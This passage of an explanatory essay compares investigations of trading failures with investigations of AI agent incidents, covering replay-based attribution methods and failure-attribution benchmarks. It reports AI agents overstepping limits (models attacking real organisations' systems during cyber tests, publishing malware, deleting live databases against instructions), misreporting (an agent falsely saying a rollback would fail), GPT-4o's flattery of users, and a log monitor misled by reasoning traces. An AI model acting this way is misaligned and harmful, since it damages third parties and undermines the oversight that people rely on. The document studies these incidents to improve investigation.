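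The order is therefore good evidence about how the code failed and which controls Knight lacked, but much weaker evidence about why its staff made the choices they did. Its facts are also worth checking against other sources. Knight's quarterly filing of 9 August 2012, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), refers to software installed "that day", but the SEC dates the installation from 27 July. Knight also wrote that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their capital requirements throughout, while the SEC mentions "significant net capital problems". Knight filed eight days after the failure, when its internal review had only begun, so the dates in the SEC's later order are probably more reliable.

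### Details that popular accounts add

Many engineers know the story from blog posts. *Knightmare* (Seven, 2014) and *The Eighth Server* (Voss) both describe the main mechanism correctly, but each includes details that are absent from the order or conflict with it.

| Popular account | What the SEC or Knight reported |
|---|---|
| Knight had tested the new code thoroughly (Seven) | The order does not describe any testing of the new code |
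| There was no kill switch (Seven) | Knight had no procedure to halt SMARS, but the order does not rule out a means of doing so |
| Knight went bankrupt in 45 minutes (Seven) | Knight had "substantial doubt" that it could survive, and raised $400 million from investors on 6 August |
| A script reported that it had installed the code on all eight servers (Voss) | A technician did not copy the code to one server, and the order mentions no script |
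| Knight installed the code the day before (Voss) | Installation took place in stages from 27 July |
| Power Peg was a test routine that bought high and sold low (Voss) | Knight had used Power Peg to fill parent orders |

The SEC itself introduced a smaller error. Its press release says the router sent more than 4 million orders, but its administrative order gives 4 million as the number of trades and says only that there were "millions" of orders. WilmerHale repeated the press release's figure.

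The idea of a test routine may come from Nanex, the data firm that had also disputed the official account of the Flash Crash. Later in August 2012, in an analysis reposted by the pseudonymous blogger Durden, Nanex suggested that Knight had accidentally released software for testing its trading programs. Nanex had only market data, but the theory fitted it well. A test program would buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one without tracking its holdings, which would explain the strange pattern of trades. Nanex also guessed that Knight's staff would suspect the new software first. The SEC needed information from inside Knight to determine which program sent the orders and why it didn't stop, because neither could be established from the trades alone.

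The additions also tend to support each writer's lesson. Seven writes that Knight installed the code manually, and recommends automating such work. Voss describes a script that wrongly reported success, and recommends checking which version each server is running. If Voss is right, Knight had already automated the installation, and it still failed. The SEC's statement that a technician "did not copy" the code fits Seven's version better, although the SEC does not describe the method. Checking the version on each server would have exposed the missing code in either case.

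## Finding the cause of a failure in an AI agent's run

Knight's router code would have done the same thing every time an investigator tested it. An AI agent may act differently each time investigators replay its run, even when nothing has changed, so they have to compare many replays. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Define the harmful outcome so precisely that anyone could tell from a log whether it occurred.
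2. Trace back through the log to the actions and information that led to it.
3. List the factors that may have contributed.
4. Replay the run many times unchanged, to find out how often it fails anyway.
5. Replay it as many times with one factor changed, and do this for each factor in turn.
6. Report how much difference each change made and how uncertain that figure is.

### An invented case: the deleted database

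A shop uses an AI agent to keep its storage costs down. The agent's system prompt includes an instruction to remove databases that nobody needs. One night the agent deletes the database of current orders.

The outcome to look for in replays is "the agent deletes the live orders database". Reviewers would disagree about which replays met a looser definition, such as "the agent acts carelessly".

Tracing back, the investigators find that the database service accepted the deletion because the agent's account could delete anything. Just before the deletion, the agent had written a plan in which it described the database as unused. It relied on an inventory in which an employee had labelled the live database "old test copy". The agent had also looked up the database's traffic and received figures showing orders from that day, but it didn't mention them in the plan.

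Investigators should look further back than the deletion command, because the step that does the damage usually only carries out an earlier decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains this with the example of a support agent that reads a hidden instruction to refund a customer and decides on the refund one step before issuing it.

To list the factors, investigators can work through the categories that Ezell and colleagues use, which are system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The cognitive errors may be in observation, understanding, decision-making or execution.

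| Candidate factor | Class | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt doesn't say which databases the agent may delete | System | A clear instruction to delete only test databases |
| The scaffolding doesn't ask a person to confirm deletions | System | A confirmation step |
| The account can delete any database | Contextual | Permission to delete test databases only |
| The inventory mislabels the live database | Contextual | A correct label |
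| The agent disregarded that day's orders | Cognitive | None directly |

The last row has no direct test because investigators can't switch off a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues describe such errors as closest to the harm but arising from system and contextual factors, so investigators have to change one of those factors and see whether the error goes away. Training factors are also hard to test, since testing them would mean training another model.

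Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. That does little harm here, because the classes are mainly a way to avoid overlooking something. Sidhu and colleagues also describe a taxonomy that marks each cause as "known" or "potential". All five factors in the table are only potential causes before any replays are run.

### Replaying the run with one factor changed

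The investigators restore copies of the database, the inventory and the agent's other tools as they were before the run. They replay the run 20 times unchanged and then 20 times with each of three changes.

| Change | Replays in which the agent deleted the live database | Failure rate | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 | 60% | |
| Excess permission removed | 0 of 20 | 0% | 60 points |
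| Clear instruction | 3 of 20 | 15% | 45 points |
| Correct label | 2 of 20 | 10% | 50 points |

Eight of the 20 unchanged replays ended harmlessly, so these results would be easy to misread without them. Some methods test only whether a change can turn failure into success. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements for it leads to success. With an agent like this one, five replays with no repair would include at least one success 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), so almost any change would appear to fix the failure.

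Replays can also locate the step at which the agent went wrong. Shah's method keeps the recorded steps up to some point, then has the agent redo the next step and continue from there. Suppose the agent chose the database at step 9 and sent the deletion command at step 10. Redoing step 3 prevents the deletion in 40% of replays, even if step 3 was irrelevant, because the agent then also makes the step 9 choice again. Redoing step 9 prevents it just as often, but redoing step 10 never does. Shah picks the latest step at which another try still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is step 9.

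A replay also has to start at a point that fits the change investigators make to the agent's history. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes the history an agent sees from the state of the world around it. If investigators removed the mistake from the agent's history but started the replay after the database was deleted, the agent would find the database missing with no explanation. They would then be testing its reaction to a situation that never arose in the real run.

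### How much 20 replays can establish

A rate from 20 replays is only an estimate of how often the agent would fail in the long run. If *p*₀ is the failure rate without a change, *p*₁ the rate with it and *n* the number of replays of each kind, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect is

$$(p_0 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

For the correct label, this gives 0.50 ± 0.25, so the true effect is probably between 25 and 75 percentage points. The formula is rough for so few replays. A method better suited to small samples, which combines a separate interval for each rate, gives 21 to 70 points. The investigators can be confident that the label had an effect, but they can't estimate its size precisely.

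The replays also don't show that the label mattered more than the instruction. The two results differ by one replay in 20, and distinguishing a real five-point difference from chance would take about 330 replays of each.

Even 0 deletions in 20 replays does not prove that the agent is safe. An agent that deleted the database 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 replays without deleting it. The permission gives investigators a better reason for confidence than the count does, because the database service should refuse the command. The replays are still useful for checking whether the agent gets round the refusal, for example by finding a password for another account, as the supplies agent got round its spending limit by placing smaller orders.

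Sometimes no single change makes a clear difference. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends replays that vary the model, its instructions and its tools separately where possible. If these replays don't isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", so that nobody retrains a model to work around a broken tool.

### Why the effects don't add up to the failure rate

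The three effects in the example add up to 155 points, although the agent originally failed only 60% of the time. Each change prevents most of the failures on its own, so the sum counts many failures two or three times. Dividing each effect by the original 60 points gives 100% for the permission, 75% for the instruction and 83% for the label. These percentages correctly measure how much of the problem each change alone would have removed, but they can't be shares of blame, because they add up to 258%.

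The total is very different if the investigators start with all three faults repaired and put them back one at a time. With only the excess permission restored, the agent deletes the database in 1 of 20 replays. With the permission limited, it never does so, whatever the instruction and label. Restoring the permission therefore adds 5 percentage points, and restoring the instruction or the label adds none. Each fault looked decisive in the earlier measurement but looks almost harmless in this one, because the faults do damage mainly in combination.

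The investigators therefore need a further rule to divide the blame into percentages. One is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each repair adds across every possible order of making the repairs. Three repairs can be made in six orders. Limiting the permission prevents 12 failures in the two orders where it comes first, 3 when it follows only the instruction, 2 when it follows only the label, and 1 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 31/6, or about 5.2 of the 12 failures. A simpler rule would scale the three separate effects so that they add up to 100%.

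| Factor | Share by scaling the effects | Share by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permission | 39% | 43% |
| Unclear instruction | 29% | 26% |
| Wrong label | 32% | 31% |

Shah tested the Shapley method on a simulated case with a known answer, where a bad outcome occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The method correctly assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about zero. But it requires the failure rate for every combination of repairs, and the number of combinations grows from eight for three factors to 1,024 for ten. Running 20 replays of each of those 1,024 combinations would take more than 20,000 replays, so in practice investigators estimate the Shapley values from a sample.

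The shares also depend on which factors the investigators list. If they added the missing confirmation step to the list, some of the other shares would shrink, even though the agent would be the same. A Shapley share of 43% also doesn't make whoever granted the permission 43% responsible, because responsibility depends on what they knew and what their job required. Investigators can avoid this false precision by reporting each effect separately and stating that any one of the three changes would have prevented most of the failures.

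### Checking that a replay matches the original

Everything so far assumes that a restored copy behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no AI model added randomness. They saved 24 states partway through tasks, restored each from an identical copy, and compared what happened next with the original run.

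When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored copies diverged from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. Yet five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have made the replay look perfect. The saved state had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 copies matched the original.

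The tasks ended with the same result in every case. The divergence therefore might not matter for establishing whether the harm occurred, but it would matter a great deal for a claim that a particular tool error led to a particular decision.

Exact replay may be impossible if another company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with the same text and seed, and the answers differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but it is a reason to compare failure rates over many replays rather than expect any one replay to repeat the original.

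Even if the log includes every web page that the agent read, an agent that acts differently in a replay may soon request pages that nobody stored. In the hosted test, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had already diverged from the recorded run. When a page is missing, the investigator has to use the live site, which may have changed, or invent a reply. Live tools can also do real damage again, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated ones.

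### Asking an AI model to find the faulty step

The database case needed 80 replays, and many developers would rather give the log to an AI model and ask what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When to measure how well this works. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required web research. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the "decisive" step in each log, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

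The experts spent about 84 hours labeling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They also judged from the logs alone what a correction would have achieved, without replaying the runs. A model's answer can therefore differ from a label without being wrong.

The best 2025 method for identifying which agent caused a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying which step caused it was right 14.2% of the time. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, and newer methods do much better.

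*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map how each step used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar map but lets the model select which parts of the log to open. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) keeps the steps connected to the final answer and shortens repeated text.

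| Method | Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 methods | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically designed teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, one team designed by hand | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | 52.3% | 23.6% |
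| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 logs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Log length explains much of the spread. Logs from the automatically designed teams average about 9 steps, and those from the hand-designed team average about 52. The layout of the log also affects accuracy. When Bakish and colleagues just grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, improved from 21% to 48% accuracy on the shorter logs.

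The high scores on Who&When Pro need careful interpretation. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. The labels on its 12,326 logs therefore have stronger causal support than labels assigned by reading logs, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Some data in the benchmark's files also revealed where the errors were, and *BLADE* (2026) removed it. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because models already find nearly all of the errors in them.

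A high score can also come from the way people assign labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that often gave up before finishing. By convention, people label such a run at the step where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of logs. On Who&When, the best rule of this kind is right at most 16% of the time, so the newer methods' results there do reflect skill.

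Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped trying while it could still have succeeded.

Investigators can best use a model's answer as a suggestion of where to start replaying the run. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labeled step in 72% of the Who&When cases, which could save hours of reading, but it picked the wrong step in nearly half of the cases.

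### When no single agent made the mistake

Some failures come from how a team of agents works together. In the 2025 MAST study, Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted these failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. They derived the types from 150 logs, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that the full collection contains more than 1,600.

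The types are a useful list of things to look for, but finding one in a log doesn't show that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that, by the MAST researchers' own account, checking failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". The MAST researchers tested some changes to the design of whole systems, which brought improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%. Those tests support the general diagnosis, but they don't show that the label on any particular log is correct.

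*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) went further in testing a cause. The researchers asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

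The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they had discovered this. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the five models. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for 84% of the original difference.

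That figure shows only an association, since teams that test less may also differ in other ways. Changing the teams gave stronger evidence. When the manager put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, the score rose by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped.

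The evidence has other weaknesses. The model that searched the logs for these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have introduced the hindsight bias that Allspaw described in the Knight case, although the model had to support each finding with a quotation. In a second task, a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models were versions of Claude.

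Still, the study shows why it can be a mistake to look for the one agent that made the decisive error, since each coder may have completed its own part as instructed. An investigator who replays such a failure should also try changing which agent is responsible for what.

### How far the comparison with markets holds

Ezell and colleagues mention finance and aviation as models for building institutions that can investigate AI incidents. For causal analysis, they draw on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. Shah borrows from software debugging tools, and Srinivasan and colleagues borrow from studies of bystanders and of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

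The market comparison is most useful when many programs interact. On 6 May 2010, each trading firm had a sensible reason to pause its own program, but together the pauses left sellers without buyers. The coders in the sepsis study similarly kept to their own tasks while nobody oversaw the whole. One participant's records could not have explained the harm in either case.

Both kinds of failure can also involve feedback. Waddell & Reed's algorithm may have responded to trading that its own sales had set off, and agents respond to a history they helped write. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. For one model, replacing most of the agents' shared history with an invented record of cooperation raised the cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. In both fields, correcting any one of several faults may also be enough to prevent a failure, as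 with Knight's reused flag and missed server or the permission and label in the database case.

The comparison with markets is weaker when one company owns all the agents. Traders compete and hide their strategies, and in 2010 regulators had to collect records from hundreds of firms. The agents in the sepsis study shared a goal, and the researchers could read every transcript, so finding the cause of a failure there is more like debugging. The comparison is stronger when agents belong to different companies and bargain with each other.

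The biggest difference from the market investigations is that investigators can rerun an AI agent's task. Nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without high-frequency traders, but Srinivasan and colleagues could run the same task about 30 times with a safety lead and 30 times without one. This advantage may not last, because providers retire old models. An investigator might then have to use a newer version, which could give misleading results. In the sepsis task, the same change from one agent to a team lowered the score by 1 point with one Claude model and by 59 points with another.

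Investigators of AI agents also can't read a model's rules line by line, as an engineer could with Knight's router. The model's internal state offers only limited help. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's internal state was from its usual state in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, this measure picked out the failed one 79% of the time. But when they broke the internal states down into thousands of separate features, they found almost none that were active in failing runs and quiet in successful ones. The measure could therefore help an investigator detect a probable failure, but not identify its cause.

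## How AI developers have reviewed their own agents' incidents

Regulators investigated Knight Capital and the traders in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, but in three prominent AI incidents, the companies that supplied the AI investigated themselves. Anthropic replayed its agents' runs with altered evidence, OpenAI offered a hypothesis about its training, and the chief executive of the coding company Replit posted a short list of fixes.

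### Anthropic's first account: a test left open to the internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which models it was testing had broken out of a sealed environment. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions. A fourth case came to light in August.

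Each case was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, built by an outside partner, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a test machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look.

| Model | What it did | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
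| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one firm's database | Kept calling the internet a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its target shut down | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
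| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system after its target became unreachable | Treated the system as part of the exercise, after trying to abandon the task |

In July Anthropic called the first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the test set-up, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated or in scope. It was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

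On this reading, the open connection was the main cause, and the models made an understandable mistake. Most of the evidence for what they believed came from their reasoning traces.

### What the replays changed

Anthropic withdrew that reading on 9 September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Its researchers had first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems. They showed each tool's reply to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the replies as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had explicitly identified the systems as real in about 1% of cases. The researchers then replayed parts of the runs with one thing changed.

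| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | The share of replays saying the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but about 45% went ahead either way |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the server was real | None went ahead by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | 90% stopped if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
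| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% still interacted with its system, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on that system forbidding access | 23% still interacted with it |
| Internal research model | Permission to give up if the exercise was broken | All gave up within four turns of finding their target gone |

Mythos 5's false belief that the systems were not real only partly explains its attack. Evidence that they were real changed what the model wrote but barely reduced how often it attacked. Telling it outright that they were real did reduce the attacks, so the belief had some influence, but a strong suspicion was not enough to stop the model. Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real. Its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, which it considered in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

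Replays suggested that the encouraging sign from July, when the internal research model stopped, was more likely luck than a trait of the model. When the researchers replayed the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. If every ten turns brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 turns to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances were correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is true.

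In its September account, Anthropic named two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favours whatever lets the task continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment, and that closer study has mostly turned up innocent explanations. In this case, closer study pointed to faults in the models. That finding went against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes the account somewhat more credible.

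The tests had limits. Many replays started after the model had begun to act badly, so the model may partly have been continuing a pattern. In the longer replays, another AI model simulated the tools' replies, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

### Two causes and two sets of repairs

If the open connection was the cause, the obvious fix is to close it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published between the two accounts, asks testing partners to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and to end any run that leaves its scope. Partners should also check that the exercise is solvable, because agents whose target is offline often look for another one.

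Anthropic also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access," which was false in this case. An instruction still applies even if someone has misconfigured the network.

If the models' behaviour caused the incident, the fix is to change their training. Anthropic had found that training tasks that reward cheating or can't be solved honestly contribute heavily to bad behaviour. During a freeze of about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments as faulty and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

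Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose that one. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. To test their effect, researchers continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with more tasks of this sort. The copy had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the version that Anthropic chose, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased.

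Only the developer could have run this test, because it required training another model. The result suggests that the missing tasks were a contributing factor, though Anthropic found no single root cause.

Anthropic believes that a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, and it is probably right. But sealing does not address a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code to the software-sharing site GitHub. Constantin (2026) adds in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it told a project's real maintainer that a warning was unfair. A wrong setting does not explain this behaviour, and many useful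 agents need internet access to do their jobs.

Agents on general release have protections that Anthropic switched off for these tests. Anthropic estimates that its misuse filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A different monitor, which reviews logs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the reasoning trace and wrongly treated the environment as simulated, the same mistake Anthropic made in its July account. With the trace hidden, the monitor flagged about 50%.

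### What outsiders could check

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that the September assessment contradicts July's explanation, which Anthropic itself concedes. But the first explanation lasted in the press. In July, Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reported security experts' view that the main lesson was about operational controls. Even when covering the September assessment, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* told readers that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and quoted the passage about the wrong setting.

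Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld the others, saying in July that it had to protect the organisations affected. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) describes how a member of an online group correctly identified the malicious software without Anthropic's help, apparently by early August. The day after publishing its assessment, Anthropic corrected two details, including the number of neighbouring systems the internal research model had entered, which was one rather than several.

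While assembling transcripts for a review by the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had missed, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Its agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the incidents' dates and lets employees share confidential information.

Giving a reviewer access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers had much less to work with, only Anthropic's internal report, but Anthropic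 redacted nothing.

The Hugging Face case suggests that a second investigator can add a lot. OpenAI published its own report, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published another. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) judged that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people knew and lacked self-reflection, and that the outside report was far more revealing.

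flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role* disputes that the outside report was independent. OpenAI set the period under investigation, held redaction rights and chose the 285 transcripts that the investigators used on their first two visits, though they received the full set on the third. Two reports that rely on the same organisation's selection of data are not fully separate checks, as with the official account of the Flash Crash and the academic study behind it.

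### OpenAI's flattering model

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to the copy quoted on its user forum (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) hypothesized that several changes in a model update had combined to make the model flatter users more. Part of a model's training consists of scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward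 signal, which had kept flattery in check.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 4 points higher than a flattering one, while each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The honest answer still leads by 2.5 points with one new signal and by 1 point with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by half a point, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing the new signals one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

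OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and reported no test of it. A full test of the three changes would require training eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes. A smaller test, comparing the full update with a version that lacked only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, would have shown whether that signal mattered.

The combination of changes may explain why the model flattered people, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI released it, since OpenAI normally evaluates the combined model after testing each change separately. The review explains the release better. None of the launch tests measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions.

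This account explains why the decision seemed sensible at the time, an explanation Allspaw found missing from the SEC's order on Knight. OpenAI now calls the decision wrong and has promised to give testers' judgment more weight. But it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If testers object to half of all updates, always following their objections would block many harmless ones.

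The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good review of a service outage. A user in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained that the company's explanation avoided the main concern and that there was no accountability. In its second post, OpenAI admitted communication errors and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Users had seen the flattery themselves but could not examine the reward signals or test results behind OpenAI's explanation.

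### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no changes, but it deleted his live database. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work.

The rollback did work, according to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but an article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident database, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), gets the main fact wrong by referring to "permanent data loss".

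Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad in effect blamed the agent's access to the live database. That focus is practical, because separating the databases works whatever made the agent run the command. But it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the instruction, which could matter when an instruction is the only safeguard.

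A similar failure at other companies followed in April 2026. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the live database and backups of his company, PocketOS, in nine seconds. The agent was working on a test version of the software when it found a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The host, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume as the data.

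Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's system and the AI industry. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* notes that PocketOS hadn't realised what the token allowed, so PocketOS also contributed to the incident. A user's account can be as partial as a company's. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane and Railway both later said the data had been restored.

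### What an agent's explanation of itself is worth

Both agents admitted fault when their users questioned them. Replit's agent wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also claimed to have "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the disaster 95 out of 100. The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

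An agent writes its account of an incident in response to the text it has been given, which includes the record of its actions and often an angry question, even though the account reads like a witness's testimony. Some of the claims are easy to check. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and it said it had destroyed "months of work" when Lemkin had been working with it for only nine days. Its claim that it "panicked" is much harder to check against any record.

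In Anthropic's experiments, such answers depended heavily on the question. When researchers interrupted Opus 4.7 and asked whether it was authorised to enter the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it answered every time that it had none. Neither answer reveals much about its reasoning during the attack, which had hardly addressed authorisation.

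When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to claiming that everything was certainly simulated. It acknowledged harm about twice as often when told that its answer was private (27%, compared with 13%).

Another test gives a stronger reason for caution. Researchers gave two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the earlier models' transcripts as if they were their own and asked whether the reasoning had been biased. The newer models said yes in nearly every case, although they had taken no part in the attacks. A model can therefore produce a convincing admission of bias just by reading the log. Investigators can't assume that an agent knows more about its own run than the log contains, though the test doesn't rule this out.

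An agent's explanation is most useful as a source of claims to check. The PocketOS agent's list of broken rules deserves some weight, because an investigator can look for those rules in its prompt. If they are there, the agent broke rules it had been given, which is a reason to limit its permissions rather than write more rules. An agent's statement that it "panicked" deserves almost no weight. Anthropic says it trusts reasoning traces and answers to questions more than replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting traces and answers. But its July mistake came from taking traces at face value, and replays helped to correct it.

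### Measured against the market investigations

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
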